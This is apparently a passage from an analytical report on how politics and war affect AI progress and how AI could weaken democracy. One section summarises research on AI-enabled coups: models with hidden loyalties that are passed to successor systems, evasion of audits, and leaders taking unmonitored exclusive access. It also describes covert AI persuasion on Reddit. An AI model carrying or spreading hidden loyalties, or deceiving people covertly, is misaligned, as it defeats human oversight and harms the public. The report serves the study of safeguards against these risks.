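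The best estimate of the damage to start-ups covers only one part of the crackdown, the competition rules for online platforms that China introduced in February 2021. Rong, Sokol and colleagues, in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, compared 41 industries where the big platforms were active with 127 where they weren't. After the rules took effect, monthly investments in the industries with big platforms fell by 22.66% relative to the others, and the number of new companies fell by 17.37%. The rules were supposed to make room for newcomers, but investors didn't know which business models the government would punish next.

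Democracies regulate platforms too, and Rong and colleagues note that European and Californian privacy laws have had similar side effects. China imposed stricter rules more quickly, and no court or legislature could have forced the government to slow down or explain itself.

Chinese start-ups still raised a record $130.6 billion in total in 2021, in the middle of the crackdown, according to Bloomberg's *China Venture Funding Hits Record $131 Billion Despite Crackdown* (2022). GlobalData's *Venture capital investment in China startups nosedives 46.4% in 2022* (2023), which counts deals differently, reports that funding fell from $107 billion in 2021 to $57.4 billion in 2022, and attributes the fall to China's strict Covid lockdowns as well as the crackdown. The number of new technology start-ups then fell by more than 20% from 2022 to 2023, according to The Diplomat (2024).

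Much of the money moved to industries the government favoured. The Japan Times (2022) reported that investors were competing for the same few kinds of deals, such as chip companies, and paying inflated prices for start-ups that had little more than a slide presentation. Some of this investment may have helped AI. The ten largest platform companies also spent more than 500 billion yuan (about $70 billion) on research from 2020 to 2022, according to government figures cited in China Briefing's *China Signals Support for Platform Companies Amid Easing ‘Tech Crackdown’*.

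State funds can replace some of the private money that politics drives away, but only imperfectly. *Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022) found that independent Chinese funds invested less in industries exposed to the trade war with the United States, while government funds kept investing at the same rate. But ECGI's *The hidden tradeoff in public venture capital*, which studied 280 Chinese cities over 20 years, found that state funds increased early investment but reduced the number of new companies overall, because capital became concentrated in the favoured industries and left the others short.

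The crackdown harmed Chinese technology companies but didn't stop China from competing in AI. Alibaba, one of its main targets, now makes some of the country's best models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and didn't need venture capital. The lasting harm may be that some companies were never founded, which is difficult to measure.

Control has since become more selective. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, the political scientist Kaire (2026) says Xi Jinping has put AI policy under a close ally, supported companies that share his priorities and disciplined more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire suspects this creates a new elite that owes its success to Xi, but thinks it is too early to know how far this has gone. Chinese regulators have also blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. This keeps the technology in China but gives future founders a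 reason to start companies elsewhere.

### Skilled immigration and research funding

American AI depends heavily on people born abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States.

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, for workers outside the country. The administration argued that employers had used the visa to replace Americans with cheaper foreign staff. Leading AI companies can afford the fee for the researchers they most want, but many universities and start-ups can't. Foreign graduates of American universities can usually switch to the visa without the fee, and a later rule gives better-paid applicants a higher chance in the annual visa lottery. Both should soften the effect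 on the largest AI companies.

The fall in student numbers may do more harm. American universities enrolled 17% fewer new foreign students in autumn 2025 than a year earlier, according to a survey by the Institute of International Education. A doctoral student arriving that autumn would probably have finished around 2030, so the loss will barely affect AI companies before then. Other countries will also gain some of the people America loses. The economist Britta Glennon found that American multinationals respond to visa limits by hiring more people abroad, particularly in Canada, India and China.

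For 2026 the administration proposed a 57% cut to the National Science Foundation, which pays for most federally funded computer science at universities. Congress, though much weaker by V-Dem's rating, rejected the cut and gave the agency $8.75 billion, about 3% less than the year before. But the agency had already cancelled more than 1,500 grants in 2025, and researchers whose funding depends on a yearly budget dispute may leave for companies or other countries.

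The administration's proposal largely spared AI research itself. This protects AI progress over the next few years better than over the next few decades, because nobody knows which neglected field will matter later. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that civilian research takes 8 to 15 years to raise business productivity.

### Tariffs and export controls

Tariffs make data centres more expensive, but the administration has exempted much of what AI companies need most. In April 2025 it left servers and chips out of its broad new tariffs. In January 2026 it put a 25% tariff on some advanced AI chips, but not on those imported for American data centres. Tariffs on steel and aluminium, which rose to 50% in 2025, still raise the price of buildings and electrical equipment.

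If tariffs made a new data centre 15% more expensive, a company with a fixed budget would get 13% less compute. But the amount of compute the industry adds has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and at that rate the company would make up the difference in less than two months. Tariffs on chips would have to be much higher, or cover much more, to slow AI seriously.

The administration argues that tariffs bring factories back to the United States. The threat of tariffs probably encouraged TSMC to expand in Arizona, although new fabs there take years to start production. Until then, tariffs on foreign equipment make American factories more expensive to build, which works against the administration's goal.

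US export controls mostly affect China. They reduce the compute available to Chinese developers within months, while the United States mainly loses sales. When the US government restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, in April 2025, the company wrote off $4.5 billion. The government reversed the restriction about three months later. In the short term, controls may help American developers a little, because packaging and memory limit how many chips Nvidia can make, and chips not sold to China can go to them. A 2026 rule could let China buy a million H200-class chips, which together have about 4% of the computing power that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to produce that year.

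The longer-term effects are less certain. Export controls give Chinese companies a guaranteed market for their own chips and a reason to write more efficient software. China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced strict controls on exports of rare earths, which chipmaking equipment needs, then suspended them for a year after a truce with Washington.

### Permits, power and the Genesis Mission

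Electricity and construction now limit how fast companies can add compute, so faster permits could have a large effect. Power projects completed in the United States in 2023 had typically requested a grid connection about five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Elon Musk's company xAI took only 122 days in 2024 to equip a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 chips, partly by running gas turbines on the site before it had air permits for them. Nearby residents objected to the pollution.

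In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centres and to offer federal land for them. The order can save months or years where a federal permit is the obstacle, but projects often face other obstacles: local governments control zoning, utilities have long queues for grid connections, and manufacturers of gas turbines have sold most of their output years ahead. The research group Data Center Watch counted $98 billion of projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. The administration has also worked against its own goal by ordering several offshore wind farms to stop construction.

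With weaker checks on the executive, a president could override states, courts and residents to get power stations built sooner. China builds them much faster than the United States, partly because its government faces fewer checks. But democracies can simplify their permit rules by passing ordinary laws, which investors may trust more than an order that the next president can cancel.

In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to use AI in science. It is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and robotic equipment, and to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Trump's order called for a first working demonstration within 270 days. The largest planned machine connected with the effort, at Argonne National Laboratory, will have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. That is about 250,000 H100-equivalents,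 or roughly 1% of Nvidia's expected output in 2026.

The programme is too small to speed up frontier AI much by adding compute. It could do more by giving AI companies access to scientific data and laboratories they lack. It can't easily replace university research, because its projects serve goals the government has already chosen.

| Policy | Likely effect on American AI | When the effect is largest |
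|---|---|---|
| Limits on skilled immigration | Slower | After 5 to 15 years, though start-ups feel it sooner |
| Cuts to research funding | Slower | After about 10 years |
| Tariffs on chips and equipment | Slightly slower, with more domestic production later | Costs within a year, new factories after 4 to 5 years |
| Export controls | Little change or slightly faster, while China slows | Within a year, then weaker as China adapts |
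| Faster permits | Faster | After 1 to 3 years |
| Genesis Mission | Slightly faster | After 1 to 5 years |

A healthy democracy could adopt many of these policies, and Joe Biden's administration introduced the main export controls on AI chips. Democratic decline mainly adds uncertainty, because a president who faces few checks can suddenly change a fee, a tariff or an export rule.

### Why the timing matters

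Changes in money and permits affect AI progress quickly because the people and the knowledge already exist. A company that gets electricity a year early can fill its data center with chips it knows how to use. Changes in talent and basic research take longer to have an effect because people need years of training and most new ideas need years of further work.

Losing scientists also sets research back for longer than losing buildings. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), the economist Fabian Waldinger compared German university departments that lost scientists to Nazi dismissals with departments that lost buildings to Allied bombs. Losing 10% of the scientists reduced research output about four times as much as losing 10% of the buildings. The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still behind decades later.

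Geoffrey Hinton's career shows how long such a loss can take to appear in AI. He left the United States for Canada in 1987, partly because he disliked the military funding of AI under Ronald Reagan. For most of the next 25 years, his work on neural networks was unfashionable. In 2012, he and two students in Toronto built the image-recognition system that started the current boom in AI. But the loss to the United States was limited because Google bought their company a few months later.

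A simple example shows how these delays affect a forecast. Suppose permits and money make AI progress 10% faster every year, while lost talent and research make it 2% slower in the first year, 4% slower in the second, and so on. After three years, AI is about two months ahead of where it would have been. The gains and losses cancel out after nine years, and after 15 years AI is almost a year behind. The percentages are guesses, but any quick gain combined with a growing loss produces this pattern.

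If AGI is two or three years away, nationalist policies could bring it slightly closer, even if they badly damage American science. Most of the researchers who would build it already have jobs, and the students who stayed away in 2025 would still be in training. AI systems also do a growing share of the research. If they take over most of it, the country will need fewer human researchers, and compute and electricity will matter even more.

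If advanced AI is close, politics could slow it in time only by causing many senior researchers to leave at once. Foreign-born staff might leave if the government cancelled their visas or treated them as spies, and losing a few hundred people could hurt a leading laboratory within months. The fee on new visas is much milder than either of those measures.

If AGI is 15 or 20 years away, the losses have time to outweigh the gains. The next important idea might come from a student who went to Toronto or Beijing instead of Stanford, or it might be lost because the government cancelled the grant that would have funded it. Progress would slow less worldwide than in the United States, because other countries would gain some of the researchers it lost. Voters would also have several elections to change course. A new government could abolish a visa fee or a tariff in a day, but training the missing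 researchers would take ten years or more.

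## How AI could speed democratic decline

A ruler who wants to defy an election or a court needs soldiers to follow orders, police to make arrests, officials to run the ministries and taxpayers to keep paying. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Workers went on strike, civil servants ignored his instructions and the central bank refused to give him money, so he gave up after four days. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

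Rulers can sometimes get around soldiers and officials who refuse orders. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, and the Chinese government jailed him and used other commanders. But a ruler can rarely be sure in advance how many people will refuse. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove much of that uncertainty.

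### How AI could replace the people who refuse

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design. They identify three risk factors: AI that is openly loyal to an office-holder, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

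Military robots could become openly loyal to a president through a reasonable request. As commander-in-chief, a president could ask that the robots follow presidential orders. The designers might train them to obey both the law and the president without deciding what they should do when the two conflict. Even careful designers would struggle to specify the right behaviour in a constitutional crisis, when the president and Congress each claim to be acting lawfully. Forethought expects the least scrutiny during a war or another emergency, when governments are in a hurry.

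An AI with a hidden loyalty appears to serve everyone but secretly works for one person. The head of an AI company would be best placed to arrange this. Once AI did most of the company's research, the head could order it to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, some of which the army would eventually use. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but in 2025 such deception was basic and easy to detect. It also took a lot of technical work, which would have been hard to hide from colleagues. That work is becoming easier to hide as AI takes over more of the research.

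A small group could gain exclusive access to the most capable AI. Rising training costs leave fewer companies able to compete, and a company whose AI improved itself might pull far ahead of the others. Companies also use new models internally for months before releasing them. A chief executive or a president could demand the strongest version without the usual limits or monitoring, and then have better legal, political and technical advice than any opponent. Auditors with weaker AI might fail to find loyalties that the stronger AI had hidden.

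### Sudden coups and gradual backsliding

A sudden AI-enabled coup would require armed forces that depend much less on soldiers than today's do. Automating part of the army could be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units did not intervene. Armies already use AI to help choose targets and steer drones, but they still need large numbers of people.

The AI required for backsliding would be much less advanced. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. A leader could use cheap AI to check every opponent's tax returns for small mistakes and leave supporters alone. Replacing officials with AI would also remove people who might refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. This matters most in bodies that are meant to be independent, such as electoral commissions. Each step might be legal, and some voters would welcome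 it as a way to save money.

A sudden coup could be over before any court met, so protections against it would have to be in place beforehand. Democratic backsliding usually takes years and gives judges and voters several chances to stop it, but no single step may seem serious enough to resist. Backsliding could also lead to a coup, because a leader who had already weakened the legislature would find it easier to put obedient AI into the army.

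### Safeguards against concentrated power

Forethought wants companies to train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup or build hidden loyalties into other systems. It also says governments should not use AI to help the ruling party. It recommends that no single person command enough military AI to take power, and that armies use AI from several developers so that one corrupted model can't control everything.

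Independent auditors would enforce these rules by looking for hidden loyalties, with access to each model's internal workings and training data. Companies would divide development among separate teams and record how people, including the chief executive, use the strongest models. They would also disclose what their models can do to auditors, many of their own employees, and legislators from all the major parties.

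Wider access has risks too, because criminals or foreign spies could misuse a powerful model. Forethought would therefore give hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems, and have several government bodies oversee weapons research. It advises against merging the leading companies into one national project unless this is necessary to reduce other dangers, because nobody outside the project would have comparable AI to check its work.

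A leader determined to take power could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that some are difficult to remove, such as a company's terms of service, which a government can't rewrite on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic weakens that example, because the government punished the company for insisting on its terms and an appeals court let one of the penalties stand. A company that trained military AI to refuse unlawful orders might face similar penalties, and commanders may not want weapons that decide whether an order is lawful.

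Forethought's other reply is more convincing. Many people would try to seize power only if they saw an easy opportunity, so even a safeguard that a determined leader could remove would prevent some attempts.

### The conditions that helped democracy spread

AI could also weaken democracy without anyone planning a coup. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed research on why democracy spread and lasted, then considered how large-scale automation would change each cause. On this account, elites shared power largely because they needed other people as soldiers, taxpayers and skilled workers. Most European laws on universal suffrage, for example, were passed around the time of major wars.

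| Condition | How it helped democracy | How AI could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Growing equality | The rich had less to fear from voters who wanted redistribution | The owners of chips and data could become much richer than everyone else |
| Mass armies | Rulers gave people the vote in return for military service | Automated weapons reduce the need for soldiers |
| Educated workers | Employers needed them, which gave them bargaining power | AI does more of the skilled work |
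| Innovation and growth | Democracies may have been better at both | AI could produce new ideas under any kind of government |
| Success in war | Democracies chose wars carefully and had motivated soldiers and good weapons | Automated weapons make soldiers' motivation less important |
| Use of information | Central planners, as in the Soviet Union, could not process enough of it | AI could process far more of it centrally |

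Von Knebel thinks the advantage in using information is the most likely to disappear. But an AI system would still need accurate data, and officials who fear their ruler may give it false figures as readily as they gave them to a planning office.

Von Knebel considers two paths to autocracy most plausible. In one, growing inequality makes redistribution more costly for the rich, so they fight harder to block it and inequality grows further. Eventually they see little reason to share power with people whose work they don't need. In the other, governments no longer need citizens to fight, and surveillance helps them stop revolts early.

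There are several reasons for caution. The evidence on whether AI increases inequality is mixed, and cheap drones could give armed groups more power against governments. Von Knebel also focuses on democracies that rulers introduced, rather than those that citizens won through revolution. And a condition that helped create democracy may not be needed to preserve it. Britain stopped conscripting people in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took away anyone's right to vote. But both still needed volunteers, so their experience can't show what would happen if armies needed hardly anyone.

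### Surveillance and automated enforcement

Governments already use AI to do more with the staff they have. Chinese police bought more facial recognition after protests, and it seems to have reduced later unrest. In the United States, the clearest examples come from immigration enforcement. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026), a critical commentary, reports that the Department of Homeland Security listed more than 200 AI uses in January 2026, almost 40% more than in July 2025. The department's Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) accounted for 24 of the new ones. Some were still in development.

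US immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces in the street and compare them with government records. They have done this more than 100,000 times, according to a lawsuit cited in The Week's *ICE's facial scanning is the tip of the surveillance iceberg*. Even a 1% error rate would mean more than 1,000 wrong results. ICE has described the app's results as "definitive", although the app misidentified one woman twice during a raid.

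Another app, Palantir's Elite, shows agents a map of possible deportation targets. In an Oregon court case, officers testified that the map could include people who had immigrated legally and become citizens, and that its leads were generally inaccurate. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai found in February 2026 that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they believed farm workers lived. He issued a preliminary injunction because ICE had probably made unlawful arrests without warrants, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*.

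Trump won the election after promising mass deportations, and Congress wrote the immigration laws, so better tools for enforcing those laws are not in themselves a sign of democratic decline. They become one if officials use them against critics or ignore the courts. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes a case in Maine in which an agent made records on eight people who were observing arrests. The government defends the records but acknowledges that one led to a border stop. In Minnesota, a federal judge listed 96 court orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases. AI did not cause those violations, but they make it harder to rely on courts to control how ICE uses AI.

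Outside oversight is also limited. Three campaign groups argue that the department mostly polices itself and keeps more than 60 AI uses off its public list, according to Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*. Customs and Border Protection, which runs Mobile Fortify, says it monitors the app sufficiently, while ICE has said it was still developing its own checks.

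In Oregon, the software suggested places and people, but human officers made the arrests and had to explain them under oath. If machines had also made the arrests, fewer people could have testified about them before the judge.

### Persuasion in experiments and elections

In experiments, chatbots can change people's political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, people in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, typically spent about 14 minutes exchanging messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated the policy again. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and researched them for hours, moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

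AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. AI had also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers, but people were giving away part of a £1 bonus. About four and a half months later, there was no detectable effect on a new donation.

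In tests before the 2024 US presidential election, chatbots moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and about one in 25 American participants changed how they said they would vote, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which covered 19,145 people, found that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, though some models were more persuasive than others.

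Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can change people's political views while they use it for other purposes. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One version quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. It moved opinion by 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

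Both teams found that a conversation devoted to politics can change minds, so their results don't conflict. But people rarely have such a conversation with a chatbot in an ordinary week. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to discuss politics. Still, if a very popular chatbot moved votes by even one point, it could decide a close election. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that AI companies could gain power by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

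Campaigns have had little success with AI-generated advertisements so far. They spent at least $187 million on them in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 election cycle, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Over 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Their losses are weak evidence about whether the advertisements persuaded voters, because Republicans might have done even worse without them. Strategists quoted in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) thought that many of the advertisements were too absurd to work, but expected more realistic ones by 2028.

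Some campaigns also used chatbots to text voters. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied. If one in 25 of those who replied changed sides, the campaign would gain 68 votes for every 100,000 people it contacted, or about 300 in a district with 450,000 voters. Two Republican incumbents lost by about that many in November. But this estimate is generous because it assumes that everyone who replied had a full conversation and that the other party did nothing similar.

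AI has persuaded people outside a laboratory at least once. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their views. The accounts, one of which posed as a rape victim, did better than about 98% of human users. Linch (2026) describes the case in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, published in Forethought's newsletter, but still ranks AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader, mainly because its visible effects on the world are small.

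### Job loss and political anger

Forethought lists job losses among the upheavals that could make coups and backsliding more likely. Research on factory robots provides some evidence for this. In *Political Machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) found that Donald Trump did better in 2016 in parts of the United States where industry had adopted more robots. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found that western Europeans whose work was more exposed to automation were more likely to support radical-right parties.

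Workers angry about losing their jobs may be as likely to vote out a government that is weakening the courts as to support it, and a vote for a particular party is not in itself democratic decline. Factory robots are also an imperfect guide to AI, which threatens office workers more. But job loss could harm democracy even without this anger, because a strike has little force when AI can do the strikers' work.

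Governments might also come to depend less on taxes from workers. Governments funded mainly by oil are often less accountable, partly because they need little money from citizens. Forethought expects a similar problem if taxes on AI companies replace taxes on ordinary people.

### Reasons to expect less harm

Institutions can adapt. The Oregon court restricted warrantless arrests within months, American voters have since taken control of Congress from the president's party, and about 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign advertisements. But the longer record is less reassuring. Von Knebel cites research in which only a fifth of democracies avoided breakdown once decline had begun. V-Dem found that about 70% of recent declines reversed, though this figure also includes countries that lost their democracy and later regained it.

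Competition between AI companies also helps, because while several have models of similar quality, a president or chief executive who misused one would face opponents with access to another. Forethought agrees that a single leading project would be much more dangerous, but thinks a serious risk remains even with several.

AI also helps people who hold governments to account. Journalists can use it to search thousands of documents, and Brazil's courts use it to sort cases, although lawyers now use it to file more of them. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders point out in *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, published on Schneier on Security, that AI lets ordinary people write the detailed comments on proposed rules that agencies take seriously. They expect any advantage one side gains from AI to be temporary, but worry that AI companies profit whichever side is ahead. They recommend antitrust law, stronger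 protection of rights and publicly run alternatives to corporate AI.

Persuasive AI can also do good. In an experiment in Walter (2025), *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, it reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points, and the effects lasted a month. Voters can also learn to distrust persuasive AI. When DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told people that a chatbot was biased against their party, it became 28% less persuasive. But that chatbot was correcting false beliefs about economic policy, so distrust can make people resist accurate information as well as propaganda.

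Past fears about technology and elections were often exaggerated. In 2020, the British data regulator found that Cambridge Analytica, the firm accused of manipulating voters with Facebook data, had mostly used well-known methods. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Russian propaganda on Twitter before the 2016 election and found no meaningful link between seeing it and changes in attitudes or votes. 1% of the users they studied accounted for 70% of exposure to the Russian accounts.

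This record is a good reason to doubt that AI propaganda will soon decide many elections. It is much less relevant to surveillance, which American agencies already use on a large scale, or to the loss of human cooperation, which no past election technology threatened. Most of the evidence for political anger over AI comes from earlier automation. Coups without soldiers, ministries without officials and hidden loyalties in military systems all depend on AI that no government is known to have deployed. Such AI might even be a better check on power than a frightened conscript, because nobody can threaten its family to make it obey, though that would depend on who controlled its training.

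## How AI forecasts account for war and political crisis

Many of the best-known AI timelines are conditional forecasts, which hold only if no war or other disaster interrupts research. An overall forecast also covers the futures in which one does. It is the average of the conditional forecasts, each weighted by the probability of its condition. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date if peace lasts and a 20% chance if war breaks out, and the chance of war is 15%. The overall forecast is then 0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 20%, or 45.5%. Quoting the 50% without its condition overstates the chance of AGI by that date.

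### What forecasters assume

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace's team told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." Based on 1,714 answers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

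The condition was sensible because AI researchers have no special knowledge of wars or coups, but it matters more for distant dates. If a war that badly disrupts science had a 4% chance of starting each year, the chance of at least one between 2023 and 2047 would be about 62%, and the 2047 date would depend on a condition that probably won't hold. The date is also doubtful for reasons unrelated to war. A year earlier, researchers answering the same question had given a 50% chance by 2060, so changes in researchers' views of AI itself moved the forecast by 13 years.

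*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published with the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast assumes no nuclear war, pandemic or similar catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no significant disruption of supply chains. A blockade of Taiwan would violate the last assumption.

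They also published an "all-things-considered" forecast that allowed for outside influences such as geopolitics and the economy. Lifland's two models had given median dates of 2027 and 2028, and his adjusted median was 2030. Jurkovic's median moved from 2027 to 2028, and that of a group of professional forecasters moved from 2032 to 2033. Few forecasters have published a conditional and an overall forecast side by side. But the adjustment covers everything outside the models, with no separate figure for war.

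In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their only condition is "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A war isn't a deliberate slowdown, so on a literal reading these figures should already include the risk of war. But most of the methods behind them extend trends from a period when new chips arrived on time, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs.

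The omission hardly matters for a forecast about 2027. At a yearly risk of 4%, the chance of war between the update and the end of 2027 is less than 5%, and if war did break out, AI companies would keep the chips they already have. Doubts about the evidence matter more. The update relies heavily on METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in earlier years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's published report, saying it could help competitors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks the update goes in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

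War matters more in forecasts that place AGI later. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, argues that AI forecasters usually imagine a war over Taiwan as a war about AI, but that it could easily start before either government takes AGI seriously. According to the post, this simplification was reasonable while many people expected an intelligence explosion in about 2027, because an unrelated war had little time to start first. It became less reasonable once some of them moved their dates into the 2030s.

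The author wants forecasters to say when they leave out shocks such as war and political crisis, and to estimate how likely those shocks are. This is good advice, but the post is slightly unfair in claiming that the AI Futures Project's overall forecasts ignore conflict, since the 2025 version mentions geopolitics. The post also tells readers who are confident that superintelligence will arrive before 2030 to give its argument less weight. More forecasters have become confident of superintelligence by then since November 2026.

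### A separate factor for war

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) included a numerical estimate for war in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. The paper, an entry in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a demanding definition of AGI. By 2043, AI would have to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and be in use on a large scale. They divided this into ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

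| Step by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% |
| Industry builds enough chips and power stations | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
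| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 30% chance that war delays AGI beyond 2042, and so a 70% chance that it doesn't. The forecasts they collected gave a 20–45% chance of a great-power war by 2043 and a 36–71% chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan over 15 years. Their own intuitive estimates were lower, at about 10% and 30% respectively. They then raised the chance of a severe war to 40%, because a rival that sees AGI coming has a reason to attack. They multiplied this by a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI beyond 2042.

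The five possible disruptions leave a 38% chance that nothing derails AGI, which reduces the final estimate by almost two-thirds. Without them, the estimate would still be only 1.1%, because the five technical steps are so unlikely to all happen. The lowest of the technical probabilities, 16% for running costs, now looks too pessimistic because the cost of using AI has fallen so fast since the forecast.

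Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any calculation that multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to produce a small number. They discuss several ways in which it can mislead:

- It may overlook other routes to the same result. They answer that their steps are general enough to cover any likely design of AGI, as long as it runs on ordinary chips.
- It may use the wrong kind of probability. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, treating it as six stages with a 50% chance each. But a candidate who has survived five stages probably has a better than even chance in the sixth. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they adjusted for this, for instance by assuming that a world close to AGI builds chip factories much faster.
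- Some steps may succeed or fail together. They suggest that a reader who believes this should keep only the least likely step in such a group and set the others to 100%.

The order of the steps also causes a problem for the war estimate. The table puts war after the construction of enough chip factories. If the factories already exist, a war over Taiwan can't have prevented their construction, so a 30% chance of derailment is too high. The calculation makes more sense if the 70% chance that war doesn't derail development comes first and the 46% for chips assumes peace. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention this order in a footnote but do not pursue it.

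The expected timing of AGI matters even more. They expected that if AGI came by 2043, it would come near the end of that period, which leaves almost 20 years for a war to start and little time to recover from one. They advise anyone who expects AGI within 5 or 10 years to lower the estimates of derailment risk substantially. A 40% chance of a severe war by the end of 2042 works out to about 2.6% a year. At that rate, the chance of a severe war within five years is about 12%, and the chance of derailment falls from 30% to about 9%.

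### How likely is a war over Taiwan?

Published odds range from "unlikely" to 70%, largely because they refer to different events over different periods.

On Manifold, a prediction market where people mostly bet play money, the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan was about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. These figures come from the forum post on Taiwan, which gives Xi Jinping's age as 72, so it was written between June 2025 and June 2026. Its author thought 22% was slightly too high and had bet against it.

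American intelligence agencies were more reassuring in their annual threat assessment, which the Director of National Intelligence published on 18 March 2026 (announced in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026)). They judged that China does not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and has no fixed timetable for unification. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), they also found that Chinese officials think an invasion would be extremely challenging and carry a serious risk of failure.

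On 1 October 2026, Reuters reported that US officials considered a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 unlikely. They cited delays caused by Xi's purge of the armed forces and Beijing's wish to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election, according to passages quoted in *Chances of Chinese Attack on Taiwan in the Near Term* (Strom, 2026). Their assessment does not contradict the Pentagon's warning a few months earlier, cited in Army Times (2026), that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027.

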